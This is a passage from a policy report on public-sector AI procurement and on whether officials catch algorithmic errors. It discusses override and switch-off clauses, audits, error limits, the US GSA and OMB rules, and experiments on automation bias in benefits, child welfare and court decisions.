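The override clause has to cover what happens after an official presses the button. If a caseworker corrects a score but the payment system keeps using the old one, the recipient still loses the money. An off switch likewise needs a way to carry on without the system. A plain version might read:

> An authorised official may change or set aside any result of the System, without the Supplier's consent and at no extra charge. The official's decision replaces that result in every linked record and payment. The Agency may switch off all or part of the System at any time. The Supplier must then keep all case records available so that officials can decide cases without the System.

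Logs should record the information the system used, its output, the version that produced it, the official's decision and the reason for any override. If an update in March misread self-employed people's income, the agency could use the version numbers to find everyone affected. Without them, it would have to reopen every case since the contract began. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause from the agency that handles much of the US government's buying, would have required systems to summarise their intermediate steps and link to the sources they used. That suits a chatbot that searches documents, but the resulting records wouldn't show whether an official agreed with the answer.

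A clause on reasons should require something an official can put in a decision letter. "Your score was 87" would not meet this requirement, but "Your employer reported £1,900 in May and you told us £1,200" would, because it gives the recipient a figure to dispute. The supplier should also have to provide the factors that actually produced the result, because a language model can afterwards write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how the system reached its answer. The agency should test explanations by changing the stated factor and checking whether the result changes too.

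Suppliers often resist audits by claiming that their methods are trade secrets. Audits of a learned system can mostly avoid this dispute by testing results instead of reading code. The agency can also ask for documents on training and testing and, if serious questions remain, for an independent expert to inspect the code under a confidentiality agreement. In a rules-based system, a lawyer needs to read the rules, so the agency should own them or at least be free to publish them. M-25-22 requires only that contracts not stop agencies from disclosing a supplier's test methods and results internally, which doesn't give claimants or journalists access to them.

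A supplier can also change the model after the agency has tested it. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before it goes live, or that the supplier restore the old one if it fails. It also suggests that suppliers give notice before adding new AI features. Notice matters because an update can add AI to software that an agency bought years earlier for another purpose, and M-25-22 doesn't cover common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. The strongest clause would give the agency the new version for a trial period while the old one keeps running. GSA's March draft had a weak form of this, asking suppliers to make reasonable efforts to provide 30 days' access to a major new version before withdrawing the old one.

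Error limits turn the findings of a test into a duty. They need a definition of error, a sample, a threshold and a consequence:

> Before launch, once a year and before each new version, the Agency will test the System on at least 1,000 honest recipients from each group in Schedule A. The System must not wrongly flag more than 5% of any group, and the rates for any two groups must not differ by more than two percentage points. If the System fails a test, the Supplier must correct it within 30 days at its own cost, and the Agency need not pay for the System until it passes.

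The limit on the gap between groups is two points because, with samples of this size and error rates near 5%, chance alone can produce a difference of almost that much between groups the system treats alike. A tighter limit would need larger samples, and at an hour per file, preparing the files for even two groups already takes 2,000 hours. The agency can reuse the files as long as the supplier never sees them. US federal lawyers may hesitate over comparing groups, given the administration's rejection of disparate impact, but could still accept the 5% ceiling for each group.

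Liability clauses determine how an agency and its supplier split the cost of mistakes. If a faulty update caused 500 people to lose £2,000 each, the agency would owe them £1 million regardless of its contract with the supplier. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses. An agency that accepts such a limit on a £200,000 contract would bear at least £800,000, so it should seek a higher limit for wrongful decisions and a clause requiring the supplier to help find and correct them. It should never make recipients wait for repayment while it argues with the supplier.

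Finally, the agency needs its data back in a form that another system can read. Vought advises agencies to treat data, including any cleaning and labelling of it, as a critical asset. The log of overrides is especially valuable because each entry shows an error the system made and how an official corrected it. If only the current supplier has the log, every competitor starts at a disadvantage. M-25-22 requires contracts to permanently ban suppliers from using non-public agency data to train commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.

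### Acceptance, renewal and exit

At acceptance, when the agency confirms that the product meets the contract, it should also test its rights to override results and switch the system off. Caseworkers could override ten results, then check that the payments, letters and logs reflect the changes. The agency could also switch the system off for a day and process cases by hand. If it can't manage one day, officials are unlikely to switch the system off in a crisis. The impact assessment should be complete by acceptance, and the final payment should depend on the results of these tests.

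Agencies tend to renew contracts by default. OMB asks them to evaluate a system's value periodically and, where practicable, to set criteria for retiring it. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a policy paper for the British campaign group Open Rights Group, goes further and proposes sunset clauses, which would require a system that poses a high risk to human rights to stop after a set period unless it was approved again. The agency would then have to justify keeping the system, but it can only refuse to renew if it has a workable alternative. If moving to a new supplier would cost £600,000, the current supplier can charge almost £600,000 more than a rival before switching saves any money. This *vendor lock-in* also harms the people affected by a bad system, because the agency keeps using the system longer than it should.

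Exit terms belong in the original contract, even though M-25-22 has agencies carry them out only once they decide not to extend it. Deleting data at that stage can protect privacy but also remove records needed for appeals. GSA's March draft required suppliers to delete all government data when a contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise. A recipient may still be appealing a decision made in the contract's last month, so the agency has to export the logs and check that it can read them before the supplier deletes anything.

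### The model clauses compared

Agencies can start from the model contractual clauses for public buyers of AI published by an expert community supported by the European Commission, which updated them in March 2025. The full version is for high-risk systems and follows the duties in the AI Act, including human oversight, logs and technical documentation. A lighter version covers other systems. The full版 clauses also oblige the supplier to help the agency explain an individual result, including the main factors behind it and what would have had to change for a different outcome. An agency attaches the clauses to its ordinary contract, which must cover liability and payment.

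Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes optional contract clauses for federal buyers. The clauses distinguish between suppliers that provide an AI system and suppliers that use AI while providing some other service, such as a consultancy that drafts reports with a chatbot. In the second case, the buyer may not know that it is buying AI.

The city of San José started the GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local and state agencies in the United States, in 2023. The coalition offers a standard vendor agreement and a fact sheet on which suppliers describe their system's training data, performance and known limits. A small city alone has little influence over a large software company, but a supplier has a reason to complete the fact sheet properly when dozens of cities use the same one.

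The newest US memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, instead carries out an executive order against ideological bias in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes it as imposing transparency, documentation and disclosure duties on suppliers. The resulting documents may help an agency assess a system, but the memorandum focuses on whether a model's text is truthful and neutral. A model could meet that standard and still wrongly recommend stopping someone's allowance.

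| Instrument | Status | Most useful to affected people and officials | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Binds US federal agencies | Tests on data the supplier cannot see; protection against lock-in | Few ready-made clauses; relies on M-25-21 for human oversight |
| M-26-04 | Binds US federal agencies; LLMs only | Documentation from suppliers | Concerns bias in text, not decisions about people |
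| EU model clauses | Voluntary | Logs, oversight and help with individual explanations | Leaves liability to the main contract |
| Australian model clauses | Voluntary | Cover suppliers' own use of AI | Buyers must adapt them to each programme |
| GovAI Coalition templates | Voluntary | Common questions for suppliers | Depend on suppliers' answers |

The EU clauses are the best starting point for a system that affects individual entitlements, because they cover people's requests for the reasons behind a decision. The M-25-22 testing rules would work alongside them. Agencies anywhere can copy both and apply them to rules-based software, even where their law doesn't count it as AI.

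### Supplier limits on use in US federal contracts

Developers of large language models usually forbid certain uses, and these limits can protect affected people. If a developer prohibited using its model to refuse benefits without human review, an agency bound by that policy would need a reviewer even where no law required one.

GSA's draft clause of March 2026 would have overridden such limits. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract, and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the draft in the context of the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which had been in dispute with the Defense Department over the use of its models for all lawful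 purposes. A federal appeals court has backed the department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that other contractors may now be more careful about making such disputes public.

In June, GSA's revised draft narrowed the licence to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and to the product's commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring. GSA then issued the clause, effective 19 October 2026, as a "class deviation", a change to its own buying rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, lists the changes since June and mentions no return to the broad licence. But the final clause overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final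 Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

Under the June wording, the contract's statement of purpose sets many of the limits that a supplier's policy might otherwise have set. A licence to "summarise evidence for caseworkers" would not extend to refusing claims, while one to "support benefits administration" might. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes a public version of this limit, requiring an agency to get fresh authorisation before using a system for a new task. There is a good argument for letting governments set these limits, because voters can remove a minister but not a software company, and a supplier that can veto lawful uses could interrupt a public service. However, overriding private limits protects nobody unless public ones replace them. M-25-21 gives the public no rights to enforce, so agencies should write the contract's purpose narrowly.

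The final clause also gives officials some useful powers. The government can suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with performance issues. It can also run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety. The supplier must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes outputs worse. But this notice can come after the change, so an agency that reviews 100,000 allowances a year could review about 1,900 of them before learning of it.

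GSA may also test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports tests for bias but told Will (*‘Hallelujah’*, 2026) that she doesn't know what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thinks the final text still leaves some room for political pressure on suppliers, though less than the drafts did.

The clause covers only products in which an LLM is a material feature, which is a larger gap for civil administration. It would not cover an American equivalent of the housing agency's overpayment score, which is a conventional statistical model, or software like Robodebt's.

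### What public AI contracts contain

There is little evidence on actual contracts, partly because few outsiders can read them. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Brauneis and Goodman sent 42 public records requests to agencies in 23 American states about six prediction programs. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could provide both its algorithm and substantial detail on how developers built it. Some agencies cited trade secrets, but others had never asked their suppliers for the records. The study is old, and agencies that ignore a records request might still have good contracts. But where agencies never asked for the records, a model clause can fix the problem.

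Contract clauses have no effect when an agency acquires AI without going through the contract process. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (Johnson et al., 2024), based on interviews with employees of seven American cities, found that cities often acquire AI this way, for example through free trials, small purchases or additions to existing software. The sample is too small to show how common this is nationally, but these routes exist almost everywhere. An agency can close the gap by requiring the same few terms for any AI that affects decisions about individuals, whatever its price.

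Mackenzie-Gray Scott reports that Britain has more than 1,500 public AI contracts worth £3.35 billion, and that total contract value grew by over 800% between 2018 and 2025. He criticises weak due diligence before purchase, guidance that lacks concrete methods for rejecting a system, and the lack of mandatory procurement rules to ensure that the use of AI systems respects human rights. He also argues that reliance on a few multinational suppliers weakens competition and leaves public servants responsible for systems they can't alter. His remedies include contracts that let the state keep the data, logs and model files, a state-controlled open-source platform whose parts agencies could replace one by one, and an independent authority that could oversee purchases.

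The paper draws on other research and does not count how many of those 1,500 contracts lack an override or an audit right, so it is better evidence that the rules are weak than of what typical contracts contain. The only remedy it proposes that an agency could adopt in its next contract is keeping the data and logs. A national platform would take years and require the state to recruit engineers.

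In the United States, M-25-22 creates a transparency problem. It orders an online library of procurement resources, which may include standard clauses and negotiated prices, but only executive branch agencies can use it. Researchers can't check whether the clauses are any good, and cities and states, which administer many of the benefits at stake, can't copy them.

### Suppliers' objections

Suppliers say that terms like these raise costs, expose secrets and drive out small companies. The last objection is the most serious, because most small suppliers build on another company's model. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under GSA's March draft, the company would have to answer for its AI provider's compliance with every term, even though it uses that provider under a standard online agreement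 it has no power to negotiate. PSC (2026), an association of federal contractors, also told GSA that some requirements to pass terms down the supply chain were unworkable, and asked for a phased start.

GSA accepted part of this. In the final clause, duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the main contractor must use its "best efforts" to vet them. After termination for cause, the clause also caps a supplier's liability for the cost of removing a system at 25% of the order. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that several parts could still discourage technology companies from selling to government.

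An agency can reduce the burden further by paying for the tests itself. If preparing a test costs £50,000, it adds 5% to a £1 million contract but 50% to a £100,000 one, so charging bidders for it favours the largest companies. The agency needs to control the test files anyway, and can use them on every bid. It can also reserve the more demanding clauses for systems that affect people's entitlements and omit them for tools such as one that books meeting rooms. A central buyer such as GSA is better placed than a 200-person company to obtain notice of changes to large developers' models and continued access to old versions.

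The June draft said suppliers need not disclose source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or trade secrets. This limit is reasonable for a general-purpose model if the agency can test the model freely and get the factors behind each result. It is much less reasonable for a scoring formula built for one benefit, because a recipient may need the formula to show that it misapplies the law. A supplier that wants to keep such a formula secret can still sell it to private customers.

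Some small companies will still decide not to bid, and less competition can mean higher prices and worse systems. But terms on data return and open formats encourage competition, since a new company has little chance of replacing an established supplier that holds all the records. The housing agency might lose one bidder this year because of its audit clause but gain two at the next renewal because of its exit clause.

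## Whether officials catch the errors of AI systems

A contract can give officials a way to override a system's result, but this protects affected people only if officials use it in the right cases. Many of the rules rely on officials to do this. Canada's directive requires a human to make the final decision at its two highest impact levels, and UK law does not apply its specific safeguards when human involvement is meaningful.

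The number of overrides is a poor measure of whether officials catch errors. Suppose the hypothetical housing agency's software recommends stopping or continuing each of 1,000 allowances, and 100 of its recommendations are wrong. The table compares three ways a caseworker might review the files.

| Caseworker | Overrides | Wrong results corrected | Right results spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
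| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Overrides with some skill | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |

The caseworker who overrides at random leaves more than twice as many errors as the skilled one, though both override equally often. Reviewers reduce the total number of errors only if more than half of the results they override are wrong, which is hard to achieve when nine results in ten are right. The same reviewer can show both *automation bias*, which is accepting a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and *algorithm aversion*, which is rejecting good advice because it comes from software.

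### What 41 policies ask of the reviewer

Green argued that government algorithms should require public approval, based on a survey of 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight. Twenty, all passed or proposed laws, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion. For example, the developer of one pretrial risk score stresses that judges need not follow it. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

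Green finds a different weakness in each approach. Agencies can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Officials in courts and child welfare usually have discretion already, and he cites evidence that they often use it badly. The policies that ask for meaningful involvement never define it precisely, but they suggest that the reviewer should be able to disagree with the system, understand it and weigh all other relevant information. Green doubts this is enough. In the studies he reviews, explanations seldom helped people spot errors, and automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check.

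Officials struggle to catch errors partly because of the task they are given. Agencies often buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one's own.

He also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court judgment. The court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

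Green also argues that human oversight protects agencies and vendors from blame. Austria's employment service promoted a jobseeker assessment algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion". In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen the system.

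This charge doesn't depend on how good reviewers are, because even a competent caseworker can take the blame for a system that a manager bought. Green's broader claim, that people can't reliably oversee algorithms, depends on the experiments, many of which used members of the public instead of officials.

### Experiments on automation bias and selective adherence

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked 554 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Workers who saw a risk score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the score alone. They could not tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were. The score also influenced workers more when it raised a Black defendant's estimated risk than when it raised a white defendant's.

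A risk score can change what people care about as well as what they predict. In a later experiment by Green and Chen (2021), 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about pretrial release or government loans. Seeing a risk score made those deciding on loans more cautious, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. This effect could persist even if officials corrected every error in the score.

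Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested civil servants in three Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants judged teachers with the help of a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, the 605 participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

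The second experiment, with 904 participants, confirmed this but also found *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither effect. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also have guessed what the experiment was about. Only participants in the earlier experiments adhered selectively, so the study does not prove that officials do.

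In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Dutch police officers trusted AI recommendations more when these matched their professional judgment. An official who follows only the advice he already agrees with gains little from the software, and he will accept any of its errors that match his own.

The largest test on professionals comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant performed. Some decided alone, while others used either a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to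 a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned those using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The participants followed the two systems equally often. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, those who used the fair system favoured neither sex, and those who used the generic one favoured men. Even when a system clearly rated one applicant higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the advice too seldom to benefit from its accuracy and earned no more than people without AI, yet its bias still affected their choices.

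Most participants would also have earned more by always following either system, including the discriminatory one, than they did through their own choices. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. A caseworker whose manager counts recovered overpayments has a similar reason not to question a score. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

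Training may do more to stop people from following wrong AI advice than to stop them from rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets differ from the public in much more than their training, so the comparison can't establish why they followed wrong advice less often.

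### People and software deciding together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, where 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, and 0.27 worse in tasks that involved choosing between set options.

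The result depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One of the studies they pooled used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
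| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. The people identifying birds could tell when the AI had misidentified one. The people judging hotel reviews did little better than chance, so they had no good way to choose which of the AI's answers to reject.

This is awkward for agencies, because the case for buying a system is strongest where it outperforms the staff, which is also where a reviewer is most likely to reduce its accuracy. But accuracy in these experiments covers only what the researchers measured. A housing officer who overrides a correct calculation because the recipient is in hospital may be using discretion the law provides, and an experiment with one right answer per case would record that as a mistake.

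In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so individual figures may contain errors. But the pattern matches the 2024 results, even though the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

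The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In most human oversight in government, however, the software produces a complete answer and an official then judges all of it.

### Child welfare screeners, judges and Michigan's fraud system

The strongest evidence that officials can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners there take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. Software gives them a risk score calculated from county records. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the correct ones. Screeners were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

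Screeners in the same county also narrowed a racial gap. Cheng and colleagues, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), calculated that the software alone would have selected Black children for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. The gap in the screeners' decisions was 9 points.

According to the studies that Green reviews, American judges in several places frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In Kentucky, a 2011 law made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges departed from this default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for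 similar white defendants.

A judge may know something that the score omits, such as a threat to a witness. But this would explain the gap only if judges had such knowledge more often about Black defendants. Some of Kentucky's disparity also arose between courts. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges in mostly white rural counties changed their practice more than judges elsewhere, and that many judges gradually returned to their old habits. Such differences between counties can widen a state's racial gap even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

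Michigan provides a rare comparison of decisions made with and without staff. From October 2013, its unemployment agency looked for fraud using a system called MiDAS, which compared claimants' records with employers' and could average earnings as Robodebt did. MiDAS sent questionnaires to people it flagged, often through online accounts they no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000.

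The state later reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first two years. Robert Charette reported the results in IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018):

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share wrong | Wrong findings (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

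The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, which matters to the people spared a wrong finding. This doesn't prove that staff caused the difference, because the agency did not assign cases at random and staff may have handled those with better evidence. Even if staff caused all of it, more than four in ten of the fraud findings they took part in were wrong. "Some staff involvement" could also mean very little. An employee who saw only a mismatch in earnings and an unanswered questionnaire would have had almost no basis for correcting the software.

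### Officials and caseworkers using language models

Chatbots give advice in full sentences instead of scores, and recent experiments have begun to test them on benefits work. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food stamps. They advise applicants but do not decide claims. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's rules. A control group of 31 had no help. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside every question, and the researchers fixed in advance how many suggestions were right.

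| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even poor suggestions improved caseworkers' average accuracy. But on the questions that the control group found easiest, where caseworkers were best equipped to catch errors, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by two thirds. If 75 out of 100 caseworkers would have answered such a question correctly unaided, only about 25 would have done so after seeing the wrong suggestion.

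The same caseworkers also ignored good advice. On the hardest questions, the control group got 22% right and caseworkers with a perfect chatbot got 65%, although copying every suggestion would have given them 100%. Gosciak and her co-authors call this an "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers did rely on the chatbot too little on average, but an agency that urged them to trust it more would probably also lead them to accept more of its mistakes. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on people searching for information with a chatbot, found that trust had opposite effects on accuracy depending on whether the chatbot was right. These effects cancelled out when the researchers combined the right and wrong answers, so trust seemed not to matter.

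In Colorado, Magesh and his colleagues gave the officials who decide unemployment claims a tool that suggests follow-up questions for claimants and employers. Officials could edit, delete or add questions. In a randomised trial on past cases, officials without the tool did as well as those with it, and as quickly. Both groups produced much better questions than those in the agency's old files, and officials who used the tool rated it highly. A manager relying on a staff survey and last year's files would therefore have credited the tool with an improvement that had some other cause, perhaps the conditions of the trial. The tool may still have made officials more consistent with one another.

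*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a better result. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit, so a reviewer may be the only person who checks the claim. The study tested an assistant that supplies citations for each legal requirement. Across 204 paired comparisons, the assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by about five percentage points and cut the time per requirement by more than a quarter. Reviewers' confidence did not rise significantly.

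### Whether fluent explanations raise reliance

A language model can write a good paragraph in support of almost any answer. In an experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

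Older systems produced similar results. Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, even when, in one study, the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the screen broke down each applicant's grade by characteristic, including gender and nationality, so the generic system's bias was visible. The professionals still followed that system as often as the fair one.

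The two meta-analyses seem to conflict on whether explanations help. The 2024 one found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from generative AI when it provided them. But if the AI is usually right, explanations would produce that gain just by persuading people to accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. The 2026 analysis also can't separate the effect of explanations from other features of the experiments that used them.

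Reviewers, like claimants, need an explanation that points to something they can check, such as a payslip that may turn out to belong to someone else. The default judgment assistant supplied citations, which may partly explain its success. However, the time saved suggests that the assistant also made checking easier.

### Why some reviewers succeed

Allegheny's screeners heard what the caller said about the child, which the software did not use, so a low score could look wrong to them when the caller reported a serious injury. The Los Angeles caseworkers could check the chatbot only against their memory, because the researchers asked them not to consult other tools. Michigan's experience suggests that a second person helps less when they look at the same faulty record.

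Officials also need time to use what they know. Research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* links time pressure and complex tasks to greater reliance on software. A caseworker who has ninety seconds for a case can read a score and a summary but doesn't have time to telephone an employer.

Feedback on outcomes is scarce, and in government it is often one-sided. Judges never learn which jailed defendants would have come back to court, and a caseworker who wrongly stops an allowance hears about it only if the recipient complains. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals they interviewed wanted to know whether their decisions had been right, and wanted guidance on when to override the system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. Officials may therefore trust a system too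 much on unusual cases if it handled routine ones well in its first month.

The consequences officials face for disagreeing with an AI system can make them more or less likely to override it. *Computer Says No* (2021) notes that people who expect to answer for a decision examine it more thoroughly, which weakens automation bias. But the effect depends on what they expect to answer for. A judge who fears blame for releasing someone has a reason to override a recommendation to release, but little reason to override a recommendation to detain.

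In Poland, software introduced in 2014 sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Job centre clerks could change a profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. Nobody knows how many profiles were wrong, so the low rate doesn't prove that clerks missed errors. However, the explanations for it included lack of time and fear of supervisors, which are unrelated to whether a profile was right. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override scores but still overrode wrong ones, so such an obstacle need not stop an official who has strong evidence.

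### How far the experiments apply to agencies

The averages are a poor guide to any particular office, because almost all the variation between results in the 2024 meta-analysis reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. A finding about hotel reviews is weak evidence of how a tax inspector with twenty years' experience would perform. The success of Allegheny's screeners is equally weak evidence that a clerk who sees only a score would do as well.

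Some features of experiments probably make people look worse at catching errors than officials would be at work. Participants are often new to the task, can't ask a colleague and harm nobody if they are careless. Snow's interviews with frontline officials, in *From satisficing to artificing*, suggested that most combined an algorithm's output with their own judgment. Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deference was rare. But people with automation bias may not notice it, so interviews are likely to understate it.

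Other features of experiments make reviewers look better at catching errors than they would be in practice. Experiments are short, and researchers usually include plenty of errors so that they have something to measure. If the housing agency's software were wrong once in 200 files, a caseworker reviewing 20 files a day would meet an error about every two weeks. By then, the caseworker may be in the habit of agreeing with the software. However, Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which summarises an evaluation combining a trial with a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, notes that caseworkers tended to use their chatbot less as time went on.

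Experiments also need a right answer to compare decisions against, and discretionary decisions may not have one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this makes automation bias hard to prove in law, since a court would first have to establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. It describes expert testimony as the only workable way to prove such a claim for now.

Trials on live cases avoid some of these problems by measuring what happens to people afterwards. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a child protection trial in which workers saw risk scores for some households and not for others. Each household stayed in the same group even if someone reported it again. Children later had fewer hospital visits for injuries if workers had seen their household's score. This is good evidence that a score can help officials protect children, but it does not show how many wrong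 scores they caught. Measuring that requires knowing which scores were wrong, and in Allegheny researchers knew this only because the software had malfunctioned.

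## Giving officials the authority, information and time to disagree

Allegheny's screeners could correct wrong scores because they had heard the caller's account and had the authority to act on it. An agency can design a caseworker's job to provide both. An example is the benefits agency whose fraud screen flags 6,500 of its 100,000 claimants a year, 4,900 of them innocent. Before launch, the agency has to decide whether the official or the software assesses a file first, which cases the software may never close, who can overrule it, and what consequences the official faces for doing so.

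### Who decides first

Officials usually see the software's score before they look at the evidence. This is quick, but they may then look only for evidence that supports the score. The agency could instead have officials record a provisional view before they see the score, and look again if the two differ. This protects independent judgment and leaves a record of every disagreement. It also takes as long as deciding without the software, and officials who have already written down an answer may defend it even when the score is correct. In the Los Angeles trial, the chatbot's suggestion appeared beside each question from the start, so the results don't show whether caseworkers would have done better by answering first.

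Hiding the score from officials who review files flagged for fraud does little, because they know that only high-scoring files reach them. The agency could mix in unflagged files, but adding one for every flagged file would double the work. Showing officials the discrepancy behind the flag, without the score, takes less work. They can then check a specific statement, such as "Payroll records show two jobs in May and the claim lists one."

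Software can also be used to check a caseworker's decision: it produces its own result, and another official reviews the cases where the two results differ. This suits decisions that officials already make well, such as calculating an award from a complete file. It doesn't help an agency choose which of 100,000 files to open, which is the purpose of a fraud screen. The benefits agency therefore needs the score to select files, but can keep it out of the decision that follows.

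### Cases the software may never close

The simplest rule is that software may close a case only in the claimant's favour. Canada's study permit tool works this way, and Brennan and colleagues proposed a similar limit for Australia's disability scheme. Under this rule, the benefits agency's software could clear a file or renew a payment, but only an official could suspend, reduce or refuse one. The rule also needs a cap on the amount software can approve, because claimants may have to repay a mistaken award.

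Some files should go to an official whatever the software recommends. These include files where two records contradict each other, where the claimant has reported an illness or a bereavement, where the law calls for discretion, or where the claimant has not replied to a letter. Both Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS treated silence as grounds for a finding against the person, but an official can telephone or notice that the letter went to an old address. If the agency finds before buying the system that these files make up half its caseload, it has much less to automate than it thought.

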